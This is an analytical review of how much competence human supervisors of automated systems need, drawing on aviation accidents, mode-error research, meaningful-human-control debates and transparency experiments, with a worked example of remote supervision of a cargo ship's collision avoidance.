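The counts do not measure how hard it is to predict what will happen. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) adds uncertainty and a fourth category, expertise, to Rasmussen's scheme. Uncertainty may come from the weather, a faulty sensor, the software or the people involved. In her account, expertise develops when someone uses their knowledge under widely varying conditions. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is therefore less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time.

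Cummings uses the four categories to divide work between people and machines. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, if reliable sensors can detect errors. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, automation can organise and filter information. Where a task needs expertise, the human should lead, with help from the machine.

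Uncertainty can change which skill-, rule- or knowledge-based tasks remain with the human. Steering is mostly skill-based, but a car whose sensors work badly in heavy rain is poorly suited to steering itself in those conditions. A route planner follows clear rules but may lack information about an accident ahead. A supervisor who has that information can correct the route, as in the "teaching" role that Sheridan and Hennessy describe.

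One emergency can require several of these arrangements at once. When an airliner lost thrust in 2009, the captain had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River, where he landed. Meanwhile, according to Cummings, the flight controls trimmed the aircraft and computed the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. She contrasts this with Air France flight 447, which crashed the same year after ice caused false sensor readings. In her view, its pilots had not acquired the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty.

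She also cites her own experiment, in which one person guided several robots through a search task. Letting the person coach the automation improved results by up to 50% compared with leaving it alone. That figure is the best case from one task, but the experiment supports dividing some jobs within a category between the person and the automation, instead of giving each category wholly to one or the other.

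In 2014, Cummings placed knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now", citing among other evidence an image-recognition system with 15.8% accuracy. That example no longer supports her conclusion, but in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) still found that such systems fundamentally lacked contextual reasoning, and argued that impressive demonstrations should not replace testing. The case for testing holds whatever the technology's particular limits. An employer can divide work between people and a system according to how the system performs in given conditions, and revise the division when the system changes.

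At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings presented her four categories as a sequence in which mastering skills frees attention for rules, and people then advance to knowledge and finally to expertise. She expected automation to keep pushing people towards the expert end. Her sequence differs from Rasmussen's scheme. It also creates a difficulty for her division of labour, because the machine takes over the skill-based and rule-based work through which supervisors would have become experts.

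### When the automation's own rules are wrong

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, apply Rasmussen's categories to the machine as well. An autopilot holding a course resembles skill-based behaviour, and software that acts when certain conditions are true resembles rule-based behaviour. They found no equivalent of knowledge-based reasoning in descriptions of advanced self-driving systems, so they leave that level to supervisors and, between software updates, to designers.

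The main example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. Originally, it acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. In two fatal crashes the sensor was wrong. A person who saw its reading and knew how aircraft fly could have reasoned that a plane that had been accelerating and climbing normally was not stalling, but the pilots' instruments did not show the reading. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings and distorted the captain's speed and altitude displays. Boeing's designers had expected pilots to recognise the fault and follow a checklist, which would have been rule-based behaviour. Instead, the crews had to work out which of many problems was real.

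van Paassen and colleagues sort failures into four classes. The last column below goes beyond their classification and suggests what each would demand of a supervisor.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | What the supervisor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator or power supply fails | A camera stops working | To notice the loss and take over that function |
| Design | The automation works as built, but its designers misjudged the situation or the user's goal | A cockpit door opens automatically when cabin pressure fails, and blocks a lavatory door | To see that the programmed response no longer serves its purpose |
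| Coordination | People cannot observe, understand or control the automation well enough | A car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist | To know what the car reacts to, and to have a control that overrides it |
| Systemic | Several functions interact badly | An automatic throttle cuts power while the autopilot holds the flight path, and the aircraft stalls | To trace several symptoms to a common cause and decide what to deal with first |

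A failure can belong to more than one class. MCAS, for example, involved both design and systemic failure. False braking often begins with a basic fault in a sensor or in the interpretation of a camera image. The driver is supposed to correct it, but van Paassen and colleagues note that there is no quick way to override the brakes. Training cannot solve that problem, so the designer has to.

They would leave a task entirely to automation only when failure does little harm, as with an airliner's entertainment system, or when the automation is very reliable and works in a setting with few outside influences. Digital engine controllers meet the second condition, and direct manual control by pilots would not make flying safer. In street traffic, the surroundings keep changing and a failure can kill, so a person still needs a real chance to control the outcome.

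## How opacity changes the competence required

To control an outcome, a supervisor has to work out in time what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Opacity makes both harder. How much more the supervisor needs to know depends on what they cannot see.

Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots under automatic control, with a supervisor ashore. Another ship is approaching from the right, heading west at the same speed. Both are four nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 20 minutes if neither turns nor slows down. The collision regulations require the supervised ship to give way. With ten minutes left, it has not turned. The supervisor cannot tell from a chart whether its collision-avoidance system has missed the other ship or will turn later.

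### Five causes of opacity

An interface can hide the automation's current mode, the setting that determines how it behaves. The cargo ship's supervisor might not be able to tell from the screen whether collision avoidance is on.

The logic may also be too complex to follow. A system might weigh the positions of a dozen ships against the water depth, the weather and the route. An engineer could reconstruct one of its choices afterwards, but a supervisor has only minutes to do so. In the Lee and Rødseth proceedings, Rødseth points out that conditions can combine in so many ways that it is hard even to design tests that cover them.

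Engineers build learned components by training them on examples, such as thousands of pictures of ships, instead of writing rules. Rødseth argues that deep learning, a common way of doing this, makes it impossible to define in advance the limits of what a component can do. A training course cannot teach supervisors these limits if the makers do not know them.

When a system is opaque because of commercial secrecy, its makers know how it works but do not tell the people who supervise it. A shipping company can negotiate for disclosure when it buys the system, but a supervisor on shift can do nothing about the secrecy.

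Finally, a software update can change how a familiar system behaves, as the Tesla drivers found when they had to relearn what their cars could do. Outdated knowledge may be more dangerous than no knowledge, because someone who remembers the old behaviour may not realise that they no longer know what the system will do.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Pilots encountered the problem of hidden modes decades ago. On early Airbus A320s, the same two digits on the autopilot panel could mean a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet a minute, depending on the mode. At a normal approach speed, the second descent is about four times as steep. French investigators considered a mix-up of this kind a likely explanation for a crash near Strasbourg in 1992.

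*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action depending on its mode, so the chapter treats it as a breakdown of person and machine together.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem in "glass cockpits", where screens had replaced most of the dials. Their report for NASA (Sarter and Woods, 1993) covers pilots' experiences with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its programmed route, and an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they draw on this series of studies to argue that flexibility places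 extra demands on pilots. Having many modes lets a pilot choose the best one for the situation, but the pilot then has to know what each mode does, remember which one is active and watch what it is doing. More automation can therefore require the supervisor to know more. When designers add modes without supporting this extra work, new kinds of error appear.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA report, traces mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what it will do. The cargo ship's supervisor could have any of them. They might believe that collision avoidance is on when the ship is only following its route. They might know that it is on but not that its harbour setting ignores ships more than two miles away. Or they might understand the setting and still not know when the ship will start to turn.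 A prominent label would help them identify the mode and a good manual would help them understand it, but to predict what the ship will do, they need long experience or a display of the system's plan.

### What the supervisor must know about the ship that has not turned

Suppose a turn ordered by hand must begin at least six minutes before the collision to avoid it, and the supervisor needs three minutes to understand the situation and get the order to the ship. The supervisor must then start assessing the situation at least nine minutes before the collision. These figures and those that follow are invented for illustration.

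If the screen shows the plan, the supervisor might see that the system is tracking the other ship and will turn right with eight minutes to go. They need to check the other ship's position against the radar and judge whether the turn leaves enough room and complies with the regulations. If it does, they can leave the system alone. If the other ship is missing from the list of tracked ships, they should take over. They need to know little about how the system usually behaves, but they still need a navigator's judgement to recognise when an easily read plan is worrying, such as one to speed up and pass ahead of the other ship.

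A supervisor who can see only the ship's behaviour has to know when this system normally turns. Suppose the system fails to detect the other ship in one encounter out of 100, and in the other 99 it begins to turn between 12 and 8 minutes before the collision would occur, with every moment equally likely. With nine minutes left, about 25 of those 99 turns have not yet begun. A supervisor who takes over whenever the ship has not begun to turn by then will do so in about 26 of the 100 encounters, only one of which is a detection failure.

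A more consistent system would be easier to supervise. If only two of the 99 turns began after the nine-minute mark, the supervisor would take over three times to catch the one miss. But the supervisor would have to watch many encounters before relying on this pattern.

Now suppose an update has delayed the turns, so that they now begin between eight and a half and seven minutes before the collision would occur. At the nine-minute mark, all 99 successful encounters look like misses. A supervisor who relies on their training will take over every time. After enough needless takeovers, they may start waiting longer, and will then be too late when the system does miss a ship. They need to know what the update changed, and to stop trusting their sense of what is normal until they have relearned it.

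The table below lists the competence that each degree of opacity requires. It is an analysis based on this example, and nobody has tested it as a standard.

| What the supervisor has to go on | What they must be able to do | What competence cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| The system's plan and the ships it is tracking | Read the plan, check it against the radar and judge whether it is safe and lawful | A second source of information, if the radar is wrong too |
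| Only the ship's behaviour | Work out the last safe moment to act, and know when this system usually turns and what it tends to miss | Certainty about a turn that has not started |
| Behaviour that has changed since training | Do all of this while setting aside old expectations and learning the new pattern | Experience of the new version on its first day |
| Behaviour whose limits even the makers do not know | Handle the encounter as if the automation were absent | A reason to trust the automation in unfamiliar conditions |

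### A crew that misread its aircraft

In 2018, the crew of a Watchkeeper, a British military drone, destroyed it by taking over unnecessarily as it was landing at West Wales Airport. They were watching the landing from a ground control station. Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstruct the accident in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* to see what it could teach people who supervise ships from shore.

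The Watchkeeper lands automatically. If its landing system does not sense contact with the ground within a set period, it abandons the attempt and climbs away to try again. On this occasion the aircraft touched down, but the system did not register the contact and began another circuit. An alert appeared on one display, but it was not very noticeable and the crew missed it. They were watching the video, which showed grass because the aircraft had drifted off the runway. Air traffic control had reported a touchdown, so the crew concluded that the aircraft had landed on the grass. One pilot pressed the button to abort the landing, which had no effect because the aircraft was already aborting. About two seconds later, the pilot cut the engine. The aircraft fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

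The crew had therefore misread the automation, which Lynch and colleagues call a mode error. The official inquiry, by the UK's Defence Safety Authority, found that cutting the engine caused the accident. It listed the crew's loss of situation awareness as a causal factor and the display as a contributing one.

The crew's experience made the misreading more convincing. Aircraft had drifted during earlier landings at this airport, so the crew were not surprised when it happened again. They also knew from trials that a Watchkeeper loses speed much faster on grass than on a runway, which meant they had to cut the engine quickly. The camera faced backwards, as it normally does during landing to protect the lens, and gave only a partial view.

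The crew did not know enough about the landing system. Their simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft has 760 possible failures and alerts. The simulator also could not combine a missed ground contact with a drift off the runway and a video picture. Lynch and colleagues accept that nobody could rehearse all 760. But this case would have been covered by the general fact that the aircraft is going to climb if the display does not show ground contact.

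It is less clear whether the crew could have used that fact, since they had about six seconds between the missed ground contact and the decision to cut the engine. (Lynch and colleagues mostly say that the crew tried to abort four seconds after the system did, but in one place they say two.) The study covers a single accident, which the team reconstructed from the official report with help from four specialists, and they acknowledge the risk of hindsight. Thales UK, which makes the Watchkeeper, helped fund the work and employed some of the team. Ships also allow far more time, but a supervisor who orders a turn just as the ship begins its own could spoil a correct manoeuvre in much the same way.

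### Judging the situation independently

One response to opacity is to require more competence of the supervisor. A supervisor who cannot see why the system is behaving as it is needs to be able to judge the encounter without the system's help.

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, describe meaningful human control as keeping a person close enough to a system's decisions to be fairly held responsible for them. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The person must be significantly involved in the decisions and have the expertise to evaluate them. Someone without that expertise can only rubber-stamp what the system does, which Albrecht and colleagues compare to pressing a button every time a light comes on.

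Some evidence suggests that experience helps. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on automated systems that mention oversight. It reports that skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms sounding. Both findings come from one 2018 study of remote ship monitoring, so they are suggestive at best.

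A strong navigator would do quite well with the crossing ship. They can use the two ships' courses and speeds to work out the last safe moment to turn, whatever software is on board. But they wouldn't know whether the system was going to turn by then. With the variable timing described earlier, an excellent navigator who had never seen the system before would take control 26 times to catch one missed turn. That many interventions may be acceptable for someone watching one ship, but probably not for someone watching six.

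Expertise also gives limited protection. Albrecht and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight, even against one's own better judgement. They add that poor communications at sea can limit the information that reaches the supervisor. Their more basic objection is that an expert who has to assess every decision is doing the job the automation was meant to take over.

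Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, help explain why competence has limits. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has four things: causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the outcome; epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation, the system and the effects of intervening; self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out; and fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

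Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. They expect a competent person to be more likely to meet the conditions, and doubt that an incompetent one could. But a competent supervisor may still have a stop button that does not work or a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly links self-control to giving people stimulating work and some autonomy.

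The Watchkeeper crew had causal power, since the engine stopped when they cut it, but they lacked epistemic access. The cargo ship's supervisor can order a turn, but may be unable to tell whether the system is already about to make one. Training can supply some of this knowledge, such as the system's usual timing, but not the system's plan for a particular encounter.

These conditions are a proposed definition, not an experimental result, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The definition does have an important consequence. They treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, which gives them the formula:

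Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions

On this view, a supervisor who lacks the necessary knowledge because the system is opaque is neither effective nor responsible for the collision. An employer cannot solve this problem by writing the responsibility into a job description.

### Knowing the limits instead

Drivers do not need to understand engines, and perhaps supervisors do not need to understand collision-avoidance software. They might only need to know its operating limits and what to do when the ship reaches them.

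Rødseth's proposal for "constrained autonomy" makes this a design requirement. In what he calls partial autonomy, the automation has limits but nobody has defined them, so the supervisor has to judge how closely to watch. He thinks designers should usually avoid this, because the supervisor may have to step in at short notice, just as with simpler automation. A constrained system has defined limits, detects when it is about to exceed them and alerts the supervisor, who has a set time to respond. If nobody responds, the ship enters a minimum-risk state, which as a last resort could mean dropping anchor or shutting down its propulsion.

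The ship must be able to continue safely without help for longer than the supervisor may take to respond, as in Rødseth and Wennersberg's later test, TDL > TMR. In the crossing example, the supervisor needs three minutes and the last safe turn is six minutes before the collision, so the alert has to come more than nine minutes before the collision. A supervisor who could count on such an alert would not need to know when the system usually turns, because they could assume that it was handling the encounter until the alert came.

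A system cannot raise an alert about a ship it has not detected, so a supervisor cannot tell from silence alone whether all is well or the system has missed a ship. The comparison with engines fails here, because a driver notices at once when the engine stops.

Knowing a system's limits can still help. Rødseth suggests defining limits for detection by weather and by the size and type of object, and for collision avoidance by the number of ships nearby, their distance and the geography. If the makers state that detection is reliable only for vessels longer than 20 metres in good visibility, a supervisor who sees a small fishing boat in fog knows that the detector may have missed it. That takes much less training than learning how the detector works, though the supervisor has to remember the limit and recognise when it applies.

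However, constrained autonomy may not lower the competence required. Rødseth would use the limits to leave the rarest situations, including some that nobody can foresee, to a human instead of the automation. This makes the automation easier to test, but the supervisor would intervene less often and need at least as much skill when they did. Rødseth also says that his team had not studied whether the approach reduces problems such as loss of situation awareness, and that it was not yet clear how easily designers could identify the limits.

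### When no competence is enough

After the update in the crossing example, any turn the system makes comes at least half a minute after the supervisor's deadline. Even an expert can't tell a late turn from a miss before that deadline. Like a beginner, the expert can only take over every time, which makes the automation pointless, or never take over, in which case there is no point in supervising. Time matters as much as opacity here, because the same system would be manageable if the supervisor could respond in one minute instead of three.

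If the supervisor cannot carry the duty, someone else has to. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) builds on two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the aim of keeping people safe. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system, not necessarily the supervisor, must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

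The tracing condition is harder to meet than it sounds because the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Suppose the engineers know that the update delays the turn but assume that supervisors will catch any miss. The supervisors accept that job but haven't heard about the delay. Nobody then meets the condition, even though the company has some people who understand the system and others who have accepted responsibility for it.

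People put in charge of a system do not necessarily feel in control of it. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings concern how people feel, not how well they supervise, but they suggest that a nominal power to intervene is a poor basis for responsibility.

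Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Calvert thinks people can have such control without operating the system themselves. They disagree mostly about what counts as control. Albrecht and colleagues require a person to be involved in every ethically weighty decision, which is impossible on a ship that avoids collisions by itself. Calvert also counts people further from the controls, including designers, regulators and those who certify the system. His definition fits the crossing example better, because the engineers who chose the timing of the turn influenced the outcome more than the supervisor did.

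If the duty moves to designers and certifiers, they may still be unable to carry it out. Calvert discusses "meaningful human certification", a proposal to test and certify both the system and the people responsible for it. He notes that how well a system should have to perform remains unsettled, and that engineers lack established methods for testing such systems rigorously. If the makers of a learned component do not know its limits, a certifier may not be able to find those limits.

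The remaining option is to restrict the system. Where responsibility matters most, Albrecht and colleagues would use the software to advise a person who makes the decisions, or give it only the parts of the job that raise no serious ethical questions. They would allow high autonomy without this kind of control where the ethical stakes are lower and tests clearly show that a system is safe. Calvert describes a narrower restriction from the debate about weapons, "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to a defined set of conditions.

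For the cargo ship, a modest restriction would be enough. The designers could require the ship to begin every avoiding turn at least ten minutes before the predicted collision. If it had not turned by then, the system would have either failed to detect the other vessel or broken the rule, and the supervisor would have a minute to decide to take over. They would take over once in 100 encounters instead of 26 times. They would have to remember only the ten-minute limit, and the rest of the software could stay as opaque as before. The rule works only if the supervisor can detect the other ship independently, for example on an unprocessed radar picture, because a chart that shows only what the system has detected will omit any ship the system missed.

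## Whether explanations from the system can replace operator competence

The cargo ship's supervisor needed the ten-minute rule because the screen did not show what the collision-avoidance system was about to do. Designers can instead have the screen show what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, which researchers call transparency. Whether a good enough display would let less experienced people do the job depends on how much they must already know to use it.

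### Three levels of explanation

The US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model with three levels that correspond roughly to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table applies them to the ship that has not yet turned. The displays are invented, and the last column is not part of the model.

| Level | What the display might show | What the supervisor must know to check it |
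|---|---|---|
| 1: what the system is doing | Collision avoidance is on, and a right turn will begin in two minutes | Whether two minutes is soon enough |
| 2: why | The other ship is crossing from the right, so this ship must give way | The collision regulations, and how to tell a crossing ship from an overtaking one |
| 3: what it expects | The ships will pass half a mile apart, with 90% confidence | Whether half a mile is enough in this traffic, and what could upset the prediction |

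For ships, *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, starts with the decision instead, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. In its example of two ships meeting head-on, the radar screen shows the ship's planned track over the next three six-minute steps, the letters "GW" for "give way", and a coming turn of 12 degrees to starboard.

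The next layer adds the analysis behind the decision. It colours the ship on a collision course red and another relevant ship orange, and marks where there is room to manoeuvre. The last layer adds the input data: a green circle around every detected ship, each ship's classification, and the state of the sensors. Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that showing everything at once would overload most supervisors.

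This order has a drawback, though, because the decision and analysis layers may look sensible even if the system has missed a ship. A supervisor could discover the failure by noticing a radar echo without a green circle, but the circles are in the last layer.

### What improved in the experiments

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 studies that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military. The results depended on what the participants had to do.

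| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with conflicting results | Better judgements in three; response times went both ways | No change found |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment | Often lower, but higher in one robot study |
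| Monitor only | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Rarely measured | Mixed |

Workload rose in only two of the 17 studies. In one, participants looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read.

Some of the disagreement about situation awareness comes from how researchers measure it. In SAGAT, they pause the simulation and ask participants questions that have right answers. In SART, participants rate their own awareness. One study that used both found an improvement only on SAGAT. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure confidence instead, which would be a serious weakness here because an explanation could make people feel better informed than they are.

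The review gives no average effect size because some studies reported hardly any statistics. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a later meta-analysis that found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis also found that people depended more on transparent automation, which is useful when the automation is right.

The clearest evidence from professionals comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators, reported in Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the displays showed its activity beside each one. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations, completed more of their tasks and reported less workload. Their self-rated situation awareness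 improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken messages explained what equipment had failed and why.

In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens listed its current and past actions. With these screens, operators noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks, while their situation awareness and workload did not change. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew operators' attention away from the plant, and that watching both the agent and the plant may have been too much for them. A supervisor ashore similarly has to watch both the ship's software and the sea around it.

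A simulator study with 34 navigators tested transparency in ship collision avoidance. Van de Merwe and colleagues built 70 traffic situations for it. In the simple ones the ship could turn either way, while in the complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy or another vessel blocked some of its options. The abstract of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on workload. It gives no effect sizes and does not say whether performance rose or fell, though the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024) says that transparency improved understanding of the system. None of the situations involved bad weather or more than one conflict at a time. They also left out technical failures, so the study could not show what happens when a sensor fault makes the explanation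 wrong.

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) review 100 studies of autonomous ships published up to March 2025. They find that unsafe actions by remote operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when a supervisor has the least time to read explanations. They propose a display that would estimate the supervisor's state, such as their workload, and adjust what it explains and when. They propose it for use alongside simulator training, not as a replacement for it.

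### Whether beginners gain as much as experts

These experiments do not directly answer whether explanations help a beginner as much as a master mariner, because none of them appears to have compared experts with beginners. Of the 17 studies in the 2022 review, 12 used people without relevant expertise, typically students or local residents. Four used experts, but two of those counted ordinary car drivers as experts. The remaining study did not describe its participants. Comparing results across studies helps little, since the nuclear operators and the students were doing very different jobs.

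The studies of proposals suggest that a beginner can benefit from explanations when the criteria for a good plan can be learned in a briefing rather than through years of experience. At least four of the six studies used non-experts, and in some of them the experimenters supplied the criteria. For example, participants compared two plans for sending out an unmanned vehicle by checking how soon it would arrive, how long it would search and how much fuel it would use. In three of the six studies, greater transparency helped people make better choices, including rejecting bad proposals.

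A shipping company could also write down some of the criteria for the crossing ship. A beginner could learn to check that the planned turn gives way to a ship on the right and passes behind it. It would be much harder to write a rule for whether half a mile is enough when a third vessel may be about to turn. Rasmussen assigned this kind of problem to knowledge-based behaviour. A supervisor can read the half-mile figure in an explanation, but still needs experience to judge whether that distance is enough.

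Explanations can replace some knowledge of the automation itself, such as when it usually turns. This is especially valuable just after a software update. Competence also does little to make up for missing information. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the two Boeing crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency, and both crews were trained pilots.

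Expertise does not guarantee that someone will use an explanation well. In one study in the 2022 review, airline pilots assessed an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. They checked the suggestions less when the display showed more information. This could mean either that the display had answered their questions or that they had become too trusting.

The most recent evidence from seafarers is a study of attitudes, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026). Jirak and colleagues showed 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers, still images of two traffic situations. Participants first judged each situation alone, then saw an assistant's decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. They found the output easy to understand (4.1 on a five-point scale) but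 tended to disagree that it had changed what they intended to do. Their trust was cautious and about the same in simple and crowded traffic.

Trust did not differ significantly with time at sea either. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because four of the five experience groups had ten people or fewer. The assistant was always right, and everyone saw its explanations, so the study could not measure whether the explanations improved decisions.

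The written comments are more informative about beginners. One respondent thought the assistant would give young officers confidence in making the safest decision. Another warned that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". Both could be right, since explanations might help junior officers with immediate decisions but, over several years, leave them with less of the judgement they need to check those explanations.

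### When the explanation is wrong

Suppose the cargo ship's software misclassifies the crossing ship as an overtaking one. The screen now shows "Overtaking vessel must keep clear. Hold course." This explanation is consistent and is based on a real rule. A beginner might have hesitated if told only to hold course, but could find the explanation convincing. A navigator would notice that the other ship is ahead, 45 degrees to the right of the bow, whereas an overtaking ship comes up from behind. The navigator needs only one piece of knowledge to catch this error, but would need a different piece to catch another.

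Pharmer and colleagues came close to testing this with students. In their first experiment, 72 psychology undergraduates who had already learned two basic collision rules steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid called Caskade. The aid recommended the better direction on 28 of the 32 problems that required a turn. The researchers told the students that Caskade took account of safety, efficiency and the collision regulations.

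The students followed correct turn advice 72% of the time, compared with 66% in an earlier experiment whose aid ignored the regulations. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% before. Both changes seem to be what an explanation should achieve, but the figures come from separate experiments and the aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions, so the students may have responded to better advice as much as to a better explanation.

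In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw how confident the aid was. They followed correct advice 76.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the others, and wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3%. The differences were 0.15 and 0.29 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant.

The confidence figures may have been too similar to help students judge the advice. The aid showed 75% to 80% confidence on the easiest problems, where it was always right, and 65% to 69% on the hardest, where it was right about 59% of the time. A student who saw 68% had little reason to suspect that the advice was much worse than usual.

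A short calculation shows how much the students' own judgement contributed. Let r be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice a person follows, and b the share of wrong advice they follow. If rejecting the advice always means turning the other way, the chance of choosing the better turn is:

P = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

For the first experiment, this gives 0.875 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.32 = 0.67. For the second, it gives 0.67 with the confidence figures and 0.68 without them. By using their own judgement, the students did worse than if they had always obeyed the aid, which would have given them 0.875 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second.

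That is a weak argument for telling beginners to obey the system, because the formula counts every mistake equally, and at sea a needless turn does far less harm than a collision. If the cargo ship's system misses one ship in 100, a supervisor who always accepts its plan is right 99 times and fails in the one case where a supervisor was needed. An explanation that made people accept more plans, good and bad alike, would raise the average score but also make that failure more likely.

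The experiments are weaker evidence of this danger than they first appear. In the second one, students who followed the supposedly wrong advice passed about 57 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. The wider gap makes this an odd example of dangerous advice. The score that classed the advice as wrong also counted efficiency and the collision regulations, but that does not fully explain such a large difference in safety.

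The students' stated trust in the aid also poorly predicted what they did. In the first experiment, differences in trust explained only about 20% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Surveys of seafarers' trust therefore cannot show who would reject a bad explanation.

van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, raises a further question: when a supervisor and a system disagree, how can anyone know which of them performs better? A beginner has a weak claim to be right, but a rule that the less experienced party should give way would leave nobody to challenge the software. To challenge it, a supervisor needs the same independent radar picture that the ten-minute rule relied on, and the competence to read it.

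### How to compare beginners with experts

A study could settle the question by giving beginners and qualified navigators the same encounters, with and without explanations, and measuring how much the explanations helped each group. Some of the explanations would have to be wrong, because if they were all correct, a beginner who simply trusted them would score as well as an expert who checked them. The errors should include a missed ship and a misapplied rule, since detecting each takes different knowledge.

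The study should also separate experience at sea from experience with the system. Giving half of each group extensive practice with the system beforehand would show which kind of experience the explanations replace. The researchers should count collisions and needless takeovers separately. They should also ask participants what was wrong with each plan they rejected, since a suspicious beginner may reject a bad plan by luck.

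Such a study would need more people than most of these experiments had. It would need about 64 beginners and 64 navigators to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' gains at the 5% significance level. This assumes that everyone works both with and without explanations and that their two scores correlate at 0.5. If different people worked in each condition, the study would need about 256 beginners and 256 navigators. Even the smaller design needs nearly twice as many navigators as the 34 in van de Merwe's experiment, and comparing the effects of practice with the automation would require even more people.

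## Whether supervisors must be able to do the job by hand

Supervisors rarely steer a ship or work out its position themselves, because the automation does both. If they must still be able to do both, employers have to recruit people with those skills and help them maintain them. If they don't need these skills, a shipping company could train people who have never worked at sea.

### Bainbridge's argument

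Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the best-known argument for keeping manual skills. It concerns chemical plants and flight decks, where designers had automated what they could and left the rest to people, including taking over when conditions became abnormal.

Bainbridge argues that people usually take over because something has gone wrong, so the actions that normally work may not be enough. An experienced plant operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. If the plant responds oddly, they may be unable to tell whether it is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong. Bainbridge concludes that someone taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average,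 though in practice they are likely to have less skill and more to do.

Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would lack their skills.

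A person taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a process manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Limiting the supervisor to monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm has to do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

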